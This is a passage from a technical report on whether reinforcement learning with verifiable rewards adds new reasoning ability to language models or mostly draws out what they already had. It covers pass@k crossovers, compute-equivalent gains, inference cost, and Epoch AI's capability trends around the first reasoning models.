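Suppose a model begins an answer with "First" 60 per cent of the time and then chooses evenly among six continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 10 per cent. The other 40 per cent of the time, it begins with "Let" and always continues the same way. Sharpening the first token with α = 4 raises the chance of "First" to 84 per cent. Sharpening complete answers instead raises the chance of "Let" to 98 per cent, because 0.4⁴ is far larger than six times 0.1⁴. Sharpening complete answers therefore favours an opening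 that leads to one likely line of reasoning.

Nobody can list all possible answers, so the method approximates this distribution. It writes an answer, repeatedly rewrites it from some point onwards, and accepts or rejects each change according to the probabilities. This takes much more inference compute than writing one answer.

Karan and Du report that a single answer chosen in this way was about as accurate as one from a model trained with a leading reinforcement learning method, and sometimes more accurate. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a faster version to get 75.8 per cent on MATH-500 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without changing its weights. In a separate experiment with different settings, RLVR on the same base model levelled off at around 72 per cent. The sampling method also preserves variety. According to *Power-SMC* (2026), the method's results keep improving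 with more samples after those of RL-trained models have stopped.

The method helps much less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested it with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. It scored 10.0 per cent, the same as ordinary sampling. On the 30 problems from 2025 it scored 13.8 per cent, against 13.3 for always taking the most probable token. It also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12 to 22 per cent. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that RLVR raised single-attempt scores on AIME 2024 by nearly 30 points. Favouring probable answers presumably helps only when the correct answer is already among the more probable ones.

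### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One objection to the crossover is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess will almost never pass all the tests. They also read the chains of thought for problems that a model solved less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 such problems. On a filtered set of AIME problems, it did so for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case.

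One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the answer is 73. The model sets up a valid equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other. The model had a workable method, but it reached 73 by luck.

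Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to check each chain several times. On ordinary pass@k, they saw the same crossover as Yue and colleagues. But when they read the answers, they saw that the base model often reached the right one through faulty reasoning. The trained model scored well on CoT-Pass@K even when every check had to approve the chain.

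So the base models' lead in mathematics comes partly from scoring only final answers, which gives credit for lucky guesses. How much of the lead this explains depends on a small model's judgement of the reasoning. Guessing also does not explain the programming results. Still, the stricter measure shows a benefit of training that pass@k misses, because sound reasoning is more useful than a lucky answer even when both earn the same score.

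### Gains that the average hides

Another objection is that pass@256 can fall even if training adds ability. If a model learns to solve 10 new problems but can no longer solve 20 old ones, its score falls despite the 10 real gains.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary RLVR causes such losses because most of its updates train the model on problems it can already solve. Suppose the model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right. If its true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is below 1 by about one part in a thousand trillion. More training on this problem can raise pass@1 but can't noticeably raise pass@256. But it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems.

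They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training set for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. That rise is better evidence of added ability than the count of newly solved problems, because a problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256.

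*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) found that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but has a good chance of solving at least once in 256. The model often learns nothing from these problems under GRPO, because many of its groups of answers contain no correct one. Updates on other problems change the same weights and can remove the rare correct solution before training reinforces it. In Zhou's three training runs, keeping the model close to its base version on such problems improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO.

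These two experiments suggest that the shrinkage comes from a fault in common training recipes and is not inevitable with RLVR. The evidence that RLVR can expand ability is weaker. Zhou's remedy preserves solutions the base model already had, and Zhou does not claim that it finds new ones.

### Which crossovers are real

The crossovers may also be weaker evidence than they look, because the gaps at large *k* are often only one or two percentage points and depend on a few problems. In September 2026, Yang's *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* applied a stricter statistical test, which requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small *k* and behind at some larger one.

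Yang tested nine public RLVR models with ordinary limits on answer length, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves of those four all crossed, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but only one crossover passed the test, and only narrowly. None of the nine models passed after a correction for running several tests. The crossovers could still be real, because Yang calculated for one of the models that 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would reveal a real loss only about a fifth of the time.

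The limit on answer length can also change the result. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model for DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, ran out of space in 31 per cent of its answers, compared with 12 per cent for DeepScaleR, and no crossover appeared. When Yang raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens, the starting model could finish more of its answers, and a statistically clear crossover appeared.

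Yang then compared four trained models with their starting models at this higher limit on 1,060 competition problems outside DeepScaleR's training data. Each model had 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Parameters | Lead with 1 attempt | Lead with 128 attempts | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
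| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL's developers argued in 2025 that RLVR extends a model's abilities if training lasts long enough and covers enough kinds of problem. ProRL has the largest lead with one attempt but falls behind with 128. Longer training therefore did not prevent the loss in competition mathematics, although this doesn't rule out gains in the other subjects ProRL trained on. The two smaller models in the table share one starting model, and the two larger ones share another. Both starting models had already learned from R1's reasoning through distillation, so the table shows what RLVR adds to a reasoning model, not to a base model.

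The losses came from few problems. ProRL never solved 33 of the 1,060 problems that its starting model had solved at least once, and it solved about 11 that the starting model had not. Training affected two AIME problems very differently, even though the starting model had solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

On the problems it could no longer solve, ProRL usually finished its reasoning and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. For nine of these problems, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution to continue. Even when given 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it reached the right answer only 17 per cent of the time.

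Yang also trained models from one 1.5-billion-parameter base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended between 10 and 17 problems behind. A version trained to imitate worked solutions was still 24 problems ahead. The comparison agrees with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation, but after thousands of attempts the GRPO models could solve almost as many problems as the base model.

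### Tasks with many steps

RLVR may add more ability on longer tasks, because improvements in each step multiply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a five-step problem on which training raises the success rate of each step from 30 to 70 per cent. If the steps are independent, the success rate on the whole problem rises from 0.24 per cent to 17 per cent.

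They tested this with four invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have seen the problems in pretraining. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then gave them problems that combined two to five operations. After training, the models regularly solved some combined problems that they had never solved in repeated sampling before. The product of the success rates on single steps predicted the results well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. The models got worse at some individual skills.

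Wang and colleagues call the combined skills new because they define an ability by whether the model succeeds in a large sample, such as 128 attempts. Their own example doesn't quite meet this standard, since a model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 1,024. Their case is stronger for longer problems. With ten steps, the untrained model would need about 170,000 attempts on average and the trained one about 35. With twenty steps, the untrained model would need almost 30 billion, too many for anyone ever to see it succeed, though it could still produce the solution in principle.

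Tasks with tools are a good place to look for this effect because a model often needs the result of one action to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. Half of the questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up that director's nationality.

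On 100 new questions of this kind, the trained model did slightly worse than the original model with one attempt, at 33.5 per cent against 36.3. It moved ahead at around four attempts, and after 64 it had solved 81 questions against 77, gaining five and losing one. This is the reverse of the usual crossover, in which the original model overtakes the trained one as attempts increase. A model that learned from written demonstrations for the same 200 training questions solved only 73.

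If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22 per cent of the time. On simpler questions, where the two searches do not depend on each other, the model again gained five and lost one. That makes ten gains and two losses in total, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time if training had no effect. The untrained model may also be able to solve a question it failed 64 times, since a model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

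Zhai and colleagues conclude that training made the model more likely to use strategies it already had, but they still call the result an expansion of ability. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model with one tool and doesn't show whether long tasks with many tools produce larger gains.

### What could be sampled and what could be used

The evidence supports the elicitation reading well for small open models given fairly short training in mathematics. RLVR mostly raises the success rate on problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. In Yang's four comparisons at the higher length limit, RLVR changed the share of problems solved within 128 attempts by about 2 percentage points at most. Two models that Yang tested at a lower limit kept much larger leads over their shared base model, but the base model had failed to finish 78 per cent of its answers. RLVR does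 not always narrow a model's abilities. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss, and changes to the training recipe reduced or reversed the losses in others.

But people can't always use an answer that a model could produce in principle. AceReason's developers reported that it solved four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model until it had solved all four. Three took up to 1,024 attempts, and the last took 5,120. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that last answer would take 51 million tokens. They could recognise it because they already knew the solution. A user who didn't would have thousands of wrong answers and no way to pick out the right one, since a majority vote can't find an answer that appears once.

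Programming is different when good tests exist, because a user can keep sampling from the base model until a program passes. For such tasks, RLVR replaces a large amount of inference compute with training. For most other hard problems, it gives users results they could not have obtained from the base model by any method in these experiments. Even a vote over 64 answers left GPT-4o far behind o1 on AIME.

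The new sampling methods suggest that much of the gain on problems like those in MATH was elicitation in the strict sense, because researchers could have obtained it without changing any weights. They have not found a comparable method for AIME. The delayed-elicitation account of o1 is therefore stronger for moderately difficult mathematics than for the hard problems where o1's lead was largest.

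It is uncertain how far these results apply to the leading developers' models. Outsiders can't run the test on o1, because OpenAI has released neither its weights nor those of its base model. The nearest evidence is a preliminary experiment in slides that Yue and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They found the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral that they describe as near the frontier, but they limited their conclusion to current RLVR "in the open-source community".

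Training runs also differ greatly in length. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates, compared with 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' own run and 100 in Yang's GRPO runs. A longer run can in principle build ability in stages. Once a model reliably solves one kind of problem, it may start to succeed occasionally on harder ones that the base model would almost never have solved, and RLVR can then reinforce those successes. ProRL's results show that more training does not guarantee this, at least in a small model. A direct test would compare R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, over thousands of attempts. Yue and colleagues said in 2025 that they were working on this comparison.

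## 2025 to 2026: how much came from training and how much from longer thinking

Whether or not RLVR taught the first reasoning models anything new, it changed their weights and led them to write much longer answers. Researchers have tried to measure the combined gain and how much of it came from each change. The split affects what the models cost to use, because a developer pays for training once but for every token of each answer.

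### The gain expressed in pretraining compute

It is hard to compare a gain of 27 points on one benchmark with a gain of 65 on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting such gains into a common unit:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute needed to reach the same score without the improvement. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

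On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters would have. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the prompt was equivalent to increasing training compute at least about ninefold. It also meant that answers took up to ten times as much compute to generate. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains on most of the other mathematics benchmarks.

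In 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied the same measure to reasoning models. Their method has three steps:

1. Take several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to their benchmark scores plotted against pretraining compute.
2. Find the point on the curve where the score equals the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
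3. Divide this by the compute used to train the corresponding model without reasoning training.

The simplest curve of this kind is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

where the fit determines *a* and *b*, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises with compute.

GPT-4o would have needed an estimated nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond.

This number depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Suppose a model scores 50 per cent, exactly on the curve, and its reasoning version scores 77 per cent. These figures are close to the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4o and o1. The table shows what the same 27-point gain would be equivalent to on three invented curves.

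| Score the curve predicts with ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 65% | about 90 |
| 78% | about 9 |
| 85% | about 5 |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to only a few models, so the slope is uncertain. The researchers repeated the calculation on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their estimates range from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. They think reasoning training most likely added less than 20 per cent to the compute used for training, which is very little for that improvement.

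A gain of 10 is large, but some earlier improvements produced larger gains on narrow tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 26 on one mathematics benchmark from having a verifier choose among 100 solutions. Cleaner training data combined with majority voting gave a gain of more than 2,000 on two others. Reasoning training stands out more for how widely it helped. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on only about a tenth of the benchmarks where it could compare reasoning models with their counterparts. One of these was GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. But benchmarks tend to consist of tasks with checkable answers, which suit RLVR best.

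The gain of 9 is about the same as the gain from the 2022 prompt on GSM8K, but it came on top of much of that earlier gain, because GPT-4o already wrote out its steps without being asked.

### Were these the right models to compare?

The calculation isolates the effect of reasoning training only if each reasoning model started from the model it is compared with, or from one very like it. The companies have since released data that help check this. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). If two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something other than predicting text better.

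oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's essay, lists OpenAI's losses next to scores on AECI, an index of general capability used by Anthropic.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, which supports comparing them. Epoch AI considered its comparison of GPT-4o with o3 the most speculative, because o3 might have started from the newer GPT-4.1. But o3's loss is also close to GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5, a chat model, was clearly better than o1 at predicting text but scored 5.5 points lower on the index.

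For Anthropic's models, oaoage gives index scores of 130 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 133 for the October 2024 version (often called Claude 3.6), and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three have almost the same loss, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain much of the gain, though similar losses don't prove that the models share a base. The index can't separate the effect of new weights from that of longer answers, because a reasoning model's score reflects both.

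### Two ways to divide the gain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking because its extended thinking can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Epoch AI assumed that the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Under that assumption, the improvement over 3.5 Sonnet with thinking off measures the effect of the training, and the further improvement with thinking on measures the effect of longer reasoning.

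Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so if the total gain is 10x and the gain with thinking off is 3.2x, longer thinking contributes the remaining factor of about 3.2. Epoch AI found a roughly even split like this between training and longer thinking.

The researchers had serious doubts about the result. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers. Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by another 10 to 20. Higher thinking limits generally gave larger gains, so the total gain depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Some test questions may also have been in the training data.

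The total could also be too low. Newer models in a family benefit from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve attributes all their improvement to compute. This makes compute look more effective than it is, so the reasoning model seems to have saved less compute than it did.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used Epoch AI's data to correct for differences in output length. He plotted each model's score against the average number of tokens it wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. On MATH level 5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking limits lie close to a straight rising line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score lies slightly below it.

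Ord read the vertical distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and this line as the effect of training, since it compares the two models at the same answer length, and the rise along the line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's best score as the effect of longer thinking. By this reading, training added 6 points on MATH level 5 and longer thinking added 28. The longer thinking used about 30 times as many tokens, so each doubling added roughly 6 points.

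| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord attributes a larger share of the gain to longer thinking than Epoch AI, which split the gain evenly, for two reasons. Epoch AI attributed the gain from the extra tokens that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with its thinking off to training, while Ord attributed it to longer thinking. Ord also divided the gain in percentage points, while Epoch AI divided it in multiples of compute, and the two scales can give different proportions.

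The figures in the equal-length column are less certain than they look. Even the shortest answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about twice as long as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Ord had to extend the line to lengths below the measured range. On OTIS Mock AIME, a straight line would soon predict scores below zero, which are impossible. Ord found that an S-shaped curve would change the exact share there, but longer thinking would still account for most of the gain.

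### Why no single split is correct

Ord's calculation changes the weights first and the length second. One could equally change the length first, by giving the original model as much inference compute as the reasoning model uses. Write B for the original model's score, R for the reasoning model's score, and "short" and "long" for the amount of inference compute. The total gain is the same in either order:

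total gain = [R(short) − B(short)] + [R(long) − R(short)]

total gain = [B(long) − B(short)] + [R(long) − B(long)]

The gain attributed to training is R(short) − B(short) in the first line and R(long) − B(long) in the second. The two are equal only if extra inference compute helps both models by the same amount.

Training's share of the gain is sometimes about the same whether it is counted before or after voting over many answers. In Uesato and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, training with STaR's loop added 18 points when the models gave one answer and about 18.5 when they voted over 96 answers. Training and voting together added 30.5 points, so training provided about 60 per cent of the gain in either order.

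For o1, the order of calculation matters much more. With one answer each, o1 beat GPT-4o by 65 points on AIME, while a vote over 64 answers gained GPT-4o 4 points. If we give GPT-4o the extra compute first, training accounts for the other 61 points, or 94 per cent. In Ord's order, training accounts for 8 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on a similar test. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models are different and OpenAI didn't say how many tokens o1 used, but most of the difference probably comes from the order.

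The results differ because Uesato and colleagues' two models could use majority voting equally well. A single chain of thought 30 times as long is only useful if the model can notice its mistakes, drop a failed approach and keep track of its progress. RLVR made models much better at this. The extra tokens would have achieved little without this training, and much of its effect would not have been visible if the models had been limited to short chains of thought.

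A graph of scores against inference compute can't show by itself how well a model uses its thinking time. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that repeated sampling, a brute-force method, also gives a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis over the range where most of the improvement happens. The smooth rise in OpenAI's inference graph for o1 could therefore come from brute force, although Ord guessed that o1 does better. GPT-4o's small gain from voting on AIME supports this guess.

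### Models that answer without writing anything out

Another way to find out how much models depend on written reasoning is to prevent it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff did this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with colleagues from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and other organisations. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge and other subjects. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to make each model answer without first writing any steps.

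They expressed the results as a time horizon, a measure introduced by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. First they recorded or estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. Then they fitted a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of this time and found where it crossed 50 per cent. A time horizon of three minutes means that the model correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person three minutes.

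Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. Horizons measured this way had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691 days). METR had reported a doubling time of 182 days on tasks where models could write out their reasoning, and METR (2026) has since put it at 131 days for the period after 2023. Over two years, the horizon grows about 4-fold if it doubles every 373 days and 16-fold if it doubles every 182 days.

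Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the improvement since then to written reasoning. This fits Ord's result, but the comparison has two weaknesses. METR's tasks are mostly software projects that take many steps and require tools, while Ward and colleagues' main results come from questions with short answers, so some of the difference in speed may come from the tasks. The confidence interval of 167 to 691 days includes 182 days, so the data don't rule out equal rates.

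Ward and colleagues lacked human times for some benchmarks and filled some of the gaps with estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. When they used only questions with measured times, the doubling time was 349 days, with a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days.

As a check that doesn't rely on human times, they measured difficulty by how many tokens o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, needed to solve each question, using its shortest successful attempt out of eight. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This limit had doubled every 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571 days.

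Models have therefore also kept improving at what they can do without writing out their reasoning, though apparently more slowly. The three-minute figure is probably too low, because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately. It also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, since GPT-5.5 has had reinforcement learning too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning does not drive this trend, which may depend on larger models. If so, today's reasoning models have improved partly by doing more within each step, as well as by taking more steps.

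### Longer thinking or larger tasks

If most progress comes from longer thinking, the price of each new ability could keep rising. Ord considered a scenario in which the length of tasks that models can do triples each year. If the cost per task also tripled, AI would cost the same relative to human labour. If the cost grew faster, the best models would become less and less competitive with people. Ord also forecast that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further.

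Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026) by separating two reasons a model might use more compute. It might be doing a larger task, which would also take a person longer, or it might be using more compute for a task of the same size. Only the second brings the cost of AI closer to the cost of a human.

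Suppose a person earns $100 an hour. One model does a one-hour task for $3, and its successor does a four-hour task for $12. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 3 per cent of the human cost. If the successor needed $200 for the four-hour task, the share would rise to 50 per cent. That kind of increase can happen only a few times before a person becomes cheaper.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress during 2025 was of the first kind. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was a likely exception, since it seems to have depended partly on using far more compute relative to the cost of a human doing the same work. Greenblatt's argument explains why rising token counts are weak evidence for Ord's view, but he illustrated it with made-up data, so it doesn't show how much costs have risen.

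METR's records of token use show that, at typical market prices, successful attempts at tasks near a model's time horizon have recently cost about 3 per cent of what a person would cost. This share has not risen as models have improved, and capping spending per task at a small fraction of the human cost barely slows the growth in time horizons. The share may look too low because it counts only successful attempts, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. It is less clear why that would hide a rising trend.

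This doesn't contradict Ord's analysis of the first gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same benchmark questions, so the answers became 30 times as long without the tasks becoming larger. By Greenblatt's definition, that gain relied on using more compute for the same work. Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether later progress has relied on it too, and the cost data support Greenblatt's view.

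### What one answer costs

The developer spreads the cost of training over all the answers a model ever gives, but pays for the tokens in each answer separately:

average cost per answer = training cost ÷ number of answers + tokens per answer × cost per token

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer to run. Reasoning training adds 20 per cent to the training cost and makes answers 30 times as long. Pretraining with ten times the compute costs $1 billion and, for simplicity, leaves the running cost unchanged.

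| Model | Average cost over 1 billion answers | Average cost over 10 billion answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 cents | 2 cents |
| With reasoning training and longer answers | 42 cents | 31 cents |
| With ten times the pretraining compute | 101 cents | 11 cents |

The early gain from reasoning added little to the cost of training but made each answer more expensive. Reasoning is therefore the cheaper way to get the improvement for a billion answers, while more pretraining is cheaper for ten billion, although a model pretrained with ten times the compute would normally be larger and cost more per token. A developer can also lower the average cost of reasoning by reserving long reasoning for difficult questions.

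The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about 3 over those eight months.

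Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of an answer falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year across different tasks. It falls because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and use better chips and software. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost is offset in about one and a half to two years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained by imitation often do better on them than in ordinary use.

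Falling costs also affect when a jump in ability reaches the economy. Benchmark records show what a model can do when someone pays for long reasoning, but most businesses will adopt the same ability only once it is cheap enough. Its effect on economic output, which Christiano's test measures, would therefore arrive later and more gradually than its effect on benchmarks.

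## Capability trends before and after the first reasoning models

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o shows the size of the immediate gain, but showing how the pace of progress changed afterwards requires a measure that covers models released over several years. A single benchmark rarely stays useful that long. o1 scored so close to perfect on MATH that later models had almost no room to improve. The two main long-running measures are Epoch AI's index of general capability and METR's time horizon. Both show faster progress since 2024, but it is less clear that the change began with o1.

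### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score of a model on a benchmark = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

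C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
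|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Researchers use a computer to fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so that they reproduce the recorded scores as closely as possible. Suppose an old model and an intermediate one have both taken an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new one have both taken a hard benchmark. Researchers can use the intermediate model's two scores to link the benchmarks and compare the old model with the new one, even though those two never took the same test.

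The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time must come from the scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index. The trend studies discussed here used the earlier version, which developed from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

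### Eight curves for four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures. The first two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The researchers built the other two with item response theory. One is a mathematics index that combines MATH level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and results from the MathArena project. The other uses only WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

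They fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is the time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others | Allows a jump, a new rate, or both |
| Piecewise line | A single line, or one that changes at one date | The data determine the date |
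| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

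A more flexible curve nearly always fits known data better, so the researchers tested the curves on data they had held back. They fitted each curve to the early scores, used it to predict the later ones, and measured the error. Then they added one more score to the early set and repeated the test. For the ECI, the first round fitted the curves to scores up to June 2024. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

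On three of the four measures, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models' line started above the line for non-reasoning models and rose two to three times as fast. The acceleration also appeared when the researchers selected models differently, for example by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

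The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a jump. On each measure, several of the smoothly accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the split. If one of those curves is right, progress was already accelerating before o1 and there was no jump. The split also had an advantage because the researchers sorted the models into two groups in hindsight, while the quadratic and exponential curves used only the dates.

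WeirdML was the exception, since a single line predicted its scores best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the acceleration would reflect what developers chose to train. But the WeirdML scores begin only about a year before the first reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

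### The size of the jump in years

In September 2026 Epoch AI redrew the two ECI trend lines. The line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14 points a year. The line through ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a 6-point gain would multiply the odds of success by about 3.5, and a 14-point gain by about 19.

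AI Impacts measures a jump by dividing the lead over the old trend by the old yearly rate, and the figures behind the graph are enough to work this out. The older line rises by 6.4 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the lines stood at about 137.3 and 132.6.

gap = 137.3 − 132.6 = 4.7 points

size of the jump = 4.7 ÷ 6.4 = 0.7 years

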